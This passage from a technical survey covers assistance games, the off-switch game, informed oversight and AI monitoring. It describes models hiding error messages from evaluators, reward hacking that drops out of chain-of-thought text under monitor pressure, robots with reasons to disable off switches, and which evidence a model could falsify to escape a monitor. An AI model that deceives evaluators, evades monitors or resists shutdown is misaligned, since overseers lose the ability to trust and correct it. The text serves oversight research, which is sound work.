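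Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call this situation a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, a person selects a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The person and the assistant then take turns acting. The reward depends on the goal, but the assistant sees only the state of the world and the person's actions. This is a POMDP in which the goal is the only hidden part of the state and stays fixed until the episode ends.

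Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with one that knows the goal. In a restricted version of the problem, the assistant loses surprisingly little reward by not knowing it. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers a step, earning 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise. If it always offers the step that suits the most probable set of goals, a refusal rules out that whole set. The remaining goals, which fit what the person did instead, had at most half the probability before the refusal. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore be wrong at most ten times. In general, its expected loss is at most the entropy of the goals, the average number of bits needed to identify one.

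In Fern and colleagues' model, the person follows a fixed rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player who can choose to teach. Researchers now call this model an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a goal θ that only the person observes. The paper proves that at least one optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

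In its example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. If θ is 0.52, a person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects such a person would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot treats this as a sign that the two are about equally valuable, the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. Demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is therefore not always the best way to teach.

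### Training with a hidden goal

In an assistance game, designers can hide the goal θ from the policy but not from the training process. The training program draws θ, gives it to a simulated person and uses it to calculate the reward. Training therefore uses privileged information even without a critic or a teacher.

The two-door game becomes an assistance game if the agent must open the door a person wants, only that person knows which door it is, and the agent can ask them at the same penalty as looking. Training then affects asking as it affected looking. If the program draws a new goal each episode, training by reward teaches the policy to ask, but if the goal never changes, the weights store it and the policy stops asking. A student that copies a teacher that knows the goal never learns to ask.

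A designer can define an assistance game correctly and still remove the agent's uncertainty about the goal by training it on a single goal. Training on many goals can also remove that uncertainty if each goal always appears with its own starting scene.

Guessing a goal is especially risky when actions are irreversible. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared two assistants in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. The first drew a goal at random from its belief and followed the best plan for it, much as the student of an informed teacher does. The second chose the action with the best expected value across all the goals. In some puzzles, the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach. The second assistant kept both reachable, while the first was less safe. But in one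 problem where the inferences about the goal were inaccurate, the first assistant sometimes helped and the second failed.

### The off-switch calculation

Much of the interest in hidden goals comes from an argument about switching machines off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot with a proposed action and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

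Suppose that the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The person tries to allow good actions and veto bad ones, but makes the wrong choice with probability e. The expected rewards are

acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

deferring: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Deferring beats acting only when p is below 1 − e, and beats switching off only when p is above e. The table shows the rewards when the person errs 10% of the time.

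| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The paper treats the general case, in which the action has an uncertain value U and the person allows it with probability π(U). The incentive to defer is

Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

If the person never errs, Δ cannot be negative, because the person vetoes only harmful actions. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

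Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations where the robot received a noisy reading of the person's preference, it produced the most value when it had the correct amount of uncertainty. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

A trained policy does not need to calculate p. Training by reward favours whichever option earned more reward across episodes that looked the same to the policy. In effect, p is the share of those episodes in which the action was good, and e is the simulated person's error rate. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, training favours deferring. If e is 0.25 instead, training favours acting, even if the real person will be much more reliable than the simulated one.

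If the goal is the same in every episode and the action always serves it, acting earns 1 and deferring earns 0.9, so training eliminates deference. Imitating an informed teacher also eliminates it, because the teacher acts when the action is good, switches itself off when the action is bad, and never needs to ask. A student that can't tell the two cases apart learns to act and switch itself off as often as the teacher does. If the action is good with probability p = 0.8, the student acts 80% of the time and switches itself off the rest, earning 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It would earn more by always acting (0.6), and more still by deferring.

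### When the agent becomes confident

Critics of this approach object that deference based on uncertainty ends once the agent is confident. They add that even an uncertain agent has a better option than obeying, which is to observe the person until it has learned all it can and then act on its own conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They note that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

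Defenders reply that a confident agent does no harm by overriding mistakes if it is right, as in the toddler's case. This assumes that the agent has learned correctly. If its initial beliefs exclude the person's true goal, or it has a poor model of how people make choices, more evidence can make it confident and wrong. The agent then has the least incentive to leave the off switch working when the person needs it most. The reply doesn't address the concern of many of the critics, who want machines to accept shutdown as protection against this failure.

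Behaviour rarely identifies a goal completely, so an agent that reasons correctly will remain uncertain about the goal. That uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer to a person only if the person's next decision could reduce it. If two possible goals would lead the person to veto the same actions, waiting for a veto can't distinguish between them.

A robot has a better reason for lasting deference when the person knows facts it lacks than when its goal is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot that knows the goal exactly may still lack a crucial fact that the person has. In the calculation above, p covers doubt about both goals and facts. The robot can therefore keep deferring after the goal leaks, as long as the person understands some situations better than it does, but this protection weakens as the robot becomes better informed.

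### Building a house without the plans

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. At the start of each episode, the program selects a house plan from a collection and shows it only to the person. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1 point.

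They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, with a simulated person who could see the plan. The resulting assistant was no help, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to place almost none. Drawing a new goal each episode makes inferring the goal worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy that infers it.

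Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated inferring the goal from acting on it. Their network reads only the history and has four outputs: the assistant's next action, the expected return, the person's next action, and the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house. The hidden plan is the training target for the block probabilities. It also affects the expected return through the rewards, and it affects the person's actions because the simulated person can see it.

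The network learns the assistant's own actions by matching the choices of a search program that tries out possible sequences of actions. The search uses the network's predicted house, not the real plan, so this teacher has no more information than its student and copying it creates no imitation gap. The predictions still tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions.

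The table shows results with the simulated person on houses that the assistants had not met in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the policy itself had learned to help.

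They also trained an assistant by imitation, recording 10,000 episodes of a simulated builder who could see the plan, removing the plan from the records and training a network to predict the builder's actions. Working with a more realistic simulated person, this assistant built 2.3% of the house, compared with 26.0% for AssistanceZero. One would expect such a gap from copying an informed teacher, but the evidence is weak because the network copied a builder rather than a helper. Further training on just nine recordings of a human helper who could not see the plan raised the figure only to 2.9%.

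Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on the human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, removing other misplaced blocks after a participant broke one or two like them.

### Private information on both sides

In these games, only the person has private information, but real machines often have information that their users lack. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the operator can't see this. Fetching the item is worth 430 to the operator if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken.

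The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is broken, so the expected value of going ahead is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would approve. The robot can ask for a review, which costs 100. Suppose the bracket really is broken, but the operator doesn't treat the request as a warning. The operator would still approve after a review, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load falls.

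If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, the operator infers the danger from the request and stops the robot. The robot doesn't know how much the operator minds accidents. If there is a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop, asking when the bracket is broken gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Averaged over all brackets, the gain is 0.3 × 320 = 96. Tong's results are theoretical, but in practice they mean that a policy trained with a simulated operator who ignores warnings will learn not to give them.

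An assistant with private information may also have a reason to hide things from the person, even if they share exactly the same goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user choosing from a list of available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, and it can only remove items from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Each removal takes away information about what is available, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions will work.

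Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything in this way if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages that the person understands. They add that real communication takes time and can fail.

They also identify two other incentives to interfere. An assistant may misreport the available options so that the person's choice reveals a preference it needs to know and wouldn't otherwise learn. Or it may simplify a choice for someone who makes mistakes. In their example, one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. They assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. After reading the summary, the person compares an expected 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average.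 After reading the full page, the person earns 3.86 on average, because they often err when the difference is only 1.

In a simulation with five products, the person saw one attribute of each product and the assistant saw a different attribute of some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products' attributes from the person only lowered the reward. Hiding became more worthwhile as the assistant knew more, until it removed too much of the person's own information. Emmons and colleagues did not test real people, whose mistakes may differ from those assumed in the model.

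### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Hidden information can also flow the other way, when someone watches a policy that knows its goal and tries to infer what the goal is. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to make this easier or harder. They maximised

E[reward] + β · I(action; goal | state)

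where I is the mutual information between the goal and the agent's action in a given state. A positive β rewards actions that reveal the goal, and a negative β penalises them. The information term equals

E[ KL( π_g ‖ π₀ ) ]

where π_g is the policy for goal g and π₀ is its average over all goals. If the agent always goes left for one of two equally likely goals and right for the other, each move reveals one bit. If it goes up in both cases, the move reveals nothing.

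In a small grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners, agents with a negative β went up as far as they could before turning. This hid the goal without making the route longer. A second agent that had to infer the goal from these moves took about 30% longer to reach it than when training rewarded the first agent for signalling the goal.

In another game, the first agent could take a short route using a key that fitted only the correct door, or hide its goal by taking a longer route using a master key. With a negative β, it learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Its rival then reached the door first or tied much less than half the time, compared with nearly always when the first agent did not hide its goal. These environments are tiny, and an agent that must reach its goal eventually reveals it.

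The same mutual information is the lowest loss a student can reach when copying a teacher whose goal it cannot see, and π₀ is the policy the student learns. A teacher trained to hide its goal is therefore easier to copy. In the original two-door game, an informed teacher's first move reveals ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy's state includes what it has seen, looking first reduces this to zero but lowers the reward by 0.1. With a penalty weight above about 0.15, the teacher would score higher by looking first, and its student would learn to look too.

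A policy's behaviour doesn't completely reveal its goal, even without any attempt to hide it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions generally fit the same behaviour. One way to construct such functions is to assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for the end of an episode, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

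This ambiguity is harmless to an assistant, because maximising either reward leads to the same actions. Other ambiguities matter more. For example, an informed expert's behaviour never shows the penalty for looking. A person who always chooses the left door may want what is behind it, or may want what is behind the other door and always choose wrongly. An observer can't tell which explanation is right from behaviour alone, without an assumption about the person's competence.

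A perfectly competent person may also be unable to convey a goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two block shapes. At a certain point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. Suppose that the robot expects the person to choose at random between equally good moves. If its initial belief in A is b, its belief after a side placement is

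b / ( b + ½(1 − b) ) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this is less than one half, so the robot builds B. Placing the block on top would also lead to B, so a person who wants A cannot get it, however rational they are.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by designing the robot for a person who chooses moves to inform it. If such a person wanted B, they would place the block on top, because that leaves the robot in less doubt. The robot can therefore infer A from a side placement, whatever it believed at first. This method gives the person control over the outcome only if they know how the robot interprets each move. A person who wants B but places the block at the side will get A.

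## Judges that see more than the model, and judges that see less

A judge is the person or program that scores the policy's outputs. Like a privileged critic, it may read information that the policy lacks, and it plays no part after deployment. But training maximises the judge's score as the reward, which a critic only estimates. If the judge consistently makes the same mistake, training reinforces behaviour that exploits it.

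### Scoring work that the judge cannot check

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the informed oversight problem. To reward good actions reliably, a judge must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good those actions are.

Greater intelligence in the judge does not guarantee this. The entry *Informed oversight* in the online encyclopedia Arbital describes an agent that must fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that the rest can still be completed. The agent solves the whole puzzle and submits a few squares. The judge can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match those squares, so it can't tell whether the agent's work is sound. In another example, the agent must produce cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. The judge can't detect such messages, so it has to give the same score to pictures with and without them.

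A comment on the entry points out that the Sudoku agent could prove its answer by showing the full solution, so the judge can reward it for doing so. This doesn't work for the picture, because there is no short proof that it contains no message. Someone could prove that it does contain one, but the agent has no reason to offer evidence against itself.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes penalties that grow as the chance of detection falls. If a forbidden action gains g and the judge detects it with probability d, a penalty above g/d makes the action unprofitable on average. Saunders assumes that the agent correctly understands the penalty scheme, but a policy that learns by trial and error does not anticipate penalties. With a detection rate of one in a thousand, training would reinforce the action about a thousand times, on average, before the first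 penalty.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) states that a judge can apply a marking rule correctly only if any two cases that look the same to it have the same acceptable answers. If two such cases have different acceptable answers, the judge will wrongly accept or reject some answer in at least one of them.

Suppose the judge in the two-door game sees what the agent does but never learns where the prize is. If the judge gives every opened door the expected value of 0.5, guessing scores 0.5 and looking first scores 0.4, so training eliminates looking. If the judge gives 1 to any door opened after a look, the agent learns to look, but it scores 0.9 whether or not it opens the door where it saw the prize.

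### Evaluators who read only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to get high scores from that model.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The evaluator sees only a log, and the assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only the driver installation, exactly as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

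Suppose a working CUDA installation is worth 6, no attempt is worth 0, an open failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −6, and the installation works half the time. When a log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure and values the log at −3.

| Assistant's choice | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −3 |
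| Install it with ordinary logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install it with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, and with these values it would do so whenever the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the evaluator sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's runs, counting underestimated runs as zero, and let E⁻ be the corresponding average underestimate. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and J are both lower, meaning that it gives up true value to correct the evaluator's underestimates.

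In the example of overjustification, an assistant installs NumPy, a software library that produces no message when it installs successfully. An evaluator who doubts that a silent installation worked may prefer an assistant that turns on detailed logging, despite disliking long logs. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

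The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy with the highest true value, and let π_obs be a policy the evaluator rates highest. If neither policy is best by both measures, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with π*.

The reason is that, for every policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side rises. The right side must rise too, which means E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

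The theorem doesn't apply when the evaluator's favourite policy is actually the best one. It also assumes that evaluators assign a probability to every possible course of events and make noisy choices based on expected values, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

They then tested whether RLHF works better if the reward model accounts for what the evaluator can't see. The evaluators were simulated, and the program had access to their exact beliefs.

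| Task | Chance that the installation works | Evaluator's reading of silence | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs with ordinary logging | Skips it |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips it | Installs with ordinary logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with detailed logging | Installs with ordinary logging |

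Modelling the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in every case but the first. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices depend only on an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward model can fit those choices perfectly and still overvalue suppression. The second case has a similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

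J_obs would equal J for an evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly. In the CUDA example, such an evaluator would know that silence from this assistant always meant a hidden failure, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. But people who rate outputs before the policy has learned to hide errors can't take that behavior into account.

### Waiting for the outcome

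One remedy is to show the judge what happened next. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that a rating given right after a conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out, so an assistant can improve its ratings by raising false hopes. A shopping assistant might say that a product has a feature it lacks. Their method uses a language model to simulate what happens after the user acts on the advice, then collects the rating. In a study with human users, assistants trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than assistants trained by RLHF with immediate ratings.

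In the two-door game, suppose the agent announces a door and the evaluator believes it. If the evaluator rates the announcement immediately, guessing scores 1 and looking first scores 0.9. If the evaluator waits until the door opens, guessing averages 0.5 and looking first still scores 0.9. Training therefore favours guessing unless the evaluator sees the outcome before rating.

The designers want the policy to learn to give advice that turns out well, without storing particular outcomes. If outcomes vary between episodes that look the same to the policy, the ratings average out, as they do with a privileged critic. If a product always disappoints its buyers, the policy can store that fact, which is useful until the product improves.

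Hindsight also has limits. When the future is simulated, a policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulation, and a rating can't reflect harm that appears only after the rating is given.

### Marking schemes and written policies

A reference answer lets a judge recognise a correct solution without being able to solve the problem. Designers usually want the policy to learn how to solve such problems, not store the answers. A detailed marking scheme makes storing them easier, as other kinds of partial credit do, because a mark from 0 to 10 can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, while a pass/fail mark can carry only one. A reference answer also helps only with what it covers, so a judge that compares final numbers will give full marks to a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

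Sometimes designers want what the judge has read to end up in the policy's weights. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in December 2024, does this with written safety rules. A model reads the relevant rules in its prompt and writes reasoning and an answer that apply them. A judge that has also read the rules selects good examples. The model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answers from prompts that omit the rules. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, only the judge sees the rules.

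This training is meant to store the rules in the model's weights, and the rules stay fixed throughout. The trained model may cite rules that are missing from its prompt, much as the students of informed copies cited a missing "reference solution", but here the weights do contain the cited content. If the designers revise the rules, the weights will still contain the old version until someone retrains the model.

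In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported using the method to train models on written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which explains part of the fall, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 0.4%.

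### What the judge reads comes under pressure

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a judge that reads it comes closer to having the same information as the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to look for reward hacking, or scoring highly in ways the designers did not intend. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, and GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini.

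The danger they identify comes from using such a judge to set the reward. Suppose a shortcut gains the model 1 point and costs it 2 if the judge notices. The judge notices every shortcut that the model discusses in its reasoning, but only 30% of the others. The expected scores are

discussed shortcut: 1 − 2 = −1

unmentioned shortcut: 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4

no shortcut: 0

When a judge penalizes shortcuts that a model discusses in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer discussing them. Dropping only the discussion earns a higher score, so training favors it. For this reason, Deliberative Alignment hid the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning.

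Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing run in which training had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of the training of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model.

| Measure | Change during the run |
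|---|---|
| Frequency of words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall therefore did not mean that the model was behaving better. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from about 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but evidently in far fewer words.

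Google also examined a comparable run after removing the judge's view of the reasoning. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The comparison does not show that this pressure caused the rise in hacking, which often increases during training anyway. Both figures come from small runs, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a full-sized run.

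A judge can read the reasoning without creating this pressure if its findings never affect the reward. Developers can then use it as a monitor to learn what the model is doing. But if they keep changing the training until the alarms stop, they may select for a model that the monitor can't catch.

### When another observer adds anything

Developers who distrust one monitor may add a second. Mahran's theory, which describes each observer by the pairs of situations it can't tell apart, specifies when this can help. Several observers together can distinguish two situations if at least one of them can, so an extra observer adds something only if it distinguishes a pair that all the existing observers confuse.

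In the CUDA example, suppose one monitor reads the log and another checks the disk.

| Situation | Log | Disk |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA skipped | No mention | Absent |
| CUDA failed | Error | Absent |
| CUDA installed | Success message | Present |

A second program that reads the same log adds no information. If the log is accurate, the disk check adds none either, because the log already distinguishes all three situations. The disk check helps when the assistant can falsify the log.

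Mahran proves exactly what the assistant could then hide. The proof assumes that the assistant controls one source of evidence, and that the evaluator knows what the other sources would show in each situation and rejects any set of readings that no possible situation would produce. The assistant can pass off situation s as s′ only if the sources it doesn't control give the same readings in both and the source it controls normally gives different ones. For example, it can make a failed installation look like a skipped one by deleting the error message, but it can't make it look like a successful one, because the evaluator would reject a success message alongside an empty disk.

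For the same reason, reading a model's chain of thought gives a monitor limited help. A model that controls what it writes there can hide whatever the monitor's other sources don't reveal. Cheng reports that Gemini models control their written reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, so independent evidence is more important for monitoring Gemini models.

The theory is less useful as a guide to imperfect monitors. It assumes that an observer either can or cannot distinguish two situations, so two monitors that draw the same distinctions count as one. Real monitors make errors, and a second monitor of the same kind can catch the first one's chance mistakes. The proof also assumes a fixed set of sources that the model controls. If the disk check started to affect the reward, training could teach the assistant to leave convincing files on the disk, and the check would no longer be independent.

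Even a perfect set of behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks an ability. Mahran proves that if a model can draw every distinction a weaker model draws, it can in principle imitate the weaker model exactly. Any judge that sees only behaviour would then give both models the same marks. The proof shows that such an imitation exists, but not whether a real model could work it out.

### An observer that shares the model's weights

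*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to give an observer access to more of the model's information by building the observer from the same network. The researchers added the observer to the open model Qwen3.6-27B as a new role alongside the ordinary assistant. After the assistant talks to the user, the observer reads the conversation and answers questions about the assistant, such as whether it ran the code it claims to have run. The assistant never sees these questions or answers.

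In one kind of training question, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond, and the program checked the prediction against real responses. In the other, the researchers put a trait in the assistant's prompt, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify it from the response without seeing the prompt. The trait is privileged information that the observer can reconstruct, because it shows in the response.

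The table compares methods on five tests of misbehaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer with shared weights | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
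| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Separate, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Separate decoder reading the model's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper takes the last row as evidence that shared weights matter, since those models had the same training data as the observer. The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, because the training may have suited those models badly. Both did much worse than the separate model that had no such training. The observer leads that separate model by 0.079.

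Mahran's criterion would not have predicted this lead. For a given model, the text of a conversation determines the internal activity it produces, so an outside monitor that reads the full text can distinguish any two conversations that the observer can. The observer's advantage must lie in what it can work out from the text. Mahran makes a similar point about models under test, which may need to draw a distinction to do a task but can draw it and still fail.

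The observer's lead over GLM-5.3, a larger outside model, nearly disappeared when the methods reasoned before stating a probability (0.823 versus 0.822). The reward-hacking test had only 40 cases, and the researchers did not test models with deliberately hidden goals.

Training the observer also changed the assistant, although the researchers had used distillation to keep its behaviour close to the original. Every other monitoring method worked better on average with the new assistant, and the score for asking it what it had done rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know why. The assistant may have become more honest about itself, or its misbehaviour may have become easier to see.

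This improvement shows that training one role can affect the other, and the effect could also be harmful. If training made the assistant deceptive, the observer might become deceptive too, since they share weights. The researchers advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

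## Oversight that relies on the model not knowing something

Some forms of oversight work only while the model lacks a particular fact. A hidden test measures skill only if the weights don't contain its answers, and a judge with a blind spot gives safe rewards only if the policy never learns where the blind spot is. Training can unintentionally put such facts into the weights, so a designer has to ask how long the fact will stay hidden and what will happen once the model learns it.

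### Hiding what people are like

Suppose people reward a model for answers they believe. An engineer asks it whether a bridge is sound. The model has processed sensor readings that indicate a crack inside a beam, but the person grading the answer has seen only photographs of fresh paint. The model could learn to report what its own calculations indicate or to predict what the grader would say. Both policies give the same answer when the grader is right, but predicting the grader gets more reward when the grader is wrong. Reward therefore never favours the honest policy, so training can produce it only if it is easier to learn.

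Christiano calls this kind of prediction the instrumental policy. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he examined making it harder to learn by telling the model little about people and hiding some details of its training, so that training would produce honest answers instead.

The proposal is close to an argument in Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network. Its developers test it on invented cities and must decide whether to trust the results. If the system contains no model of human judgement, a design that looks good to people is fairly strong evidence of a good design. If it does, training may have fitted the design to win people's approval even where that serves passengers less well. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam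 papers instead of the subject. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, which makes the audit less independent.

They also argue that human models make programming errors more dangerous. If a misplaced minus sign made a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal, the system would probably do more harm if the goal concerned people than if it concerned puzzles. A system that can predict people's mistakes is also closer to one that manipulates people.

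Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify useful tasks without a model of what people want. Withholding information about people also limits supervision, because people can hardly supervise how a system reasons without giving it a chance to learn about them.

### Why the facts get out

Christiano decided against hiding information, partly because the environment reveals it anyway. The things people make show which concepts they find natural and how they reason. An honest policy may not need this knowledge, but a policy that predicts the marker does, so training may produce a policy between the two. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be harmless but was uncomfortable relying on that. Kumar and Garrabrant had noted that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so this kind of information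 isn't hidden from them even at the start.

A model that represents the bridge in its own terms can also learn from many marked answers which features of a situation people notice and how they describe them. It can then translate its own account of the bridge into the marker's account, which omits the crack. Hiding other facts about people doesn't prevent this, because training a model on people's answers also gives it the information those answers reveal.

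Christiano's broadest objection is that the method amounts to "security through obscurity", because it requires a fixed set of facts to stay hidden from a learner that keeps getting more capable. He preferred methods that would work even if the model understood both people and its own training.

He conceded that hiding information defeats the specific arguments he had given in two earlier posts for why honest answering might be hard to train. If other approaches failed, he could imagine revisiting those arguments to look for other loopholes.

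### Making a model act as if it had forgotten

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested designs in which the AI forgets the secret however often it encounters it. The reader linked to *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, which considers an agent whose actions have no mutual information with a secret. For every action a, the probability

P(a | secret = x)

must be the same for every possible value x. If the secret is a password, the agent can't use it even after watching someone type it. If the secret is an understanding of human psychology, the agent can't use that understanding to manipulate anyone.

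This restriction also rules out much useful behaviour. In the two-door game, an agent that had to keep the prize's location secret could look, but it couldn't open the right door because its choice would reveal the location, so it would earn at most 0.5. The restriction also extends to related facts. In the post's example, the secret is a three-digit door code, and a burglar tries codes upwards from 0 and gives up after 500. If the burglar gets in, the code must be no higher than 500, so the agent can't acknowledge that the burglar is inside without revealing something about the code. Human psychology is connected to almost everything people do, so an agent that had to keep it secret could acknowledge very little.

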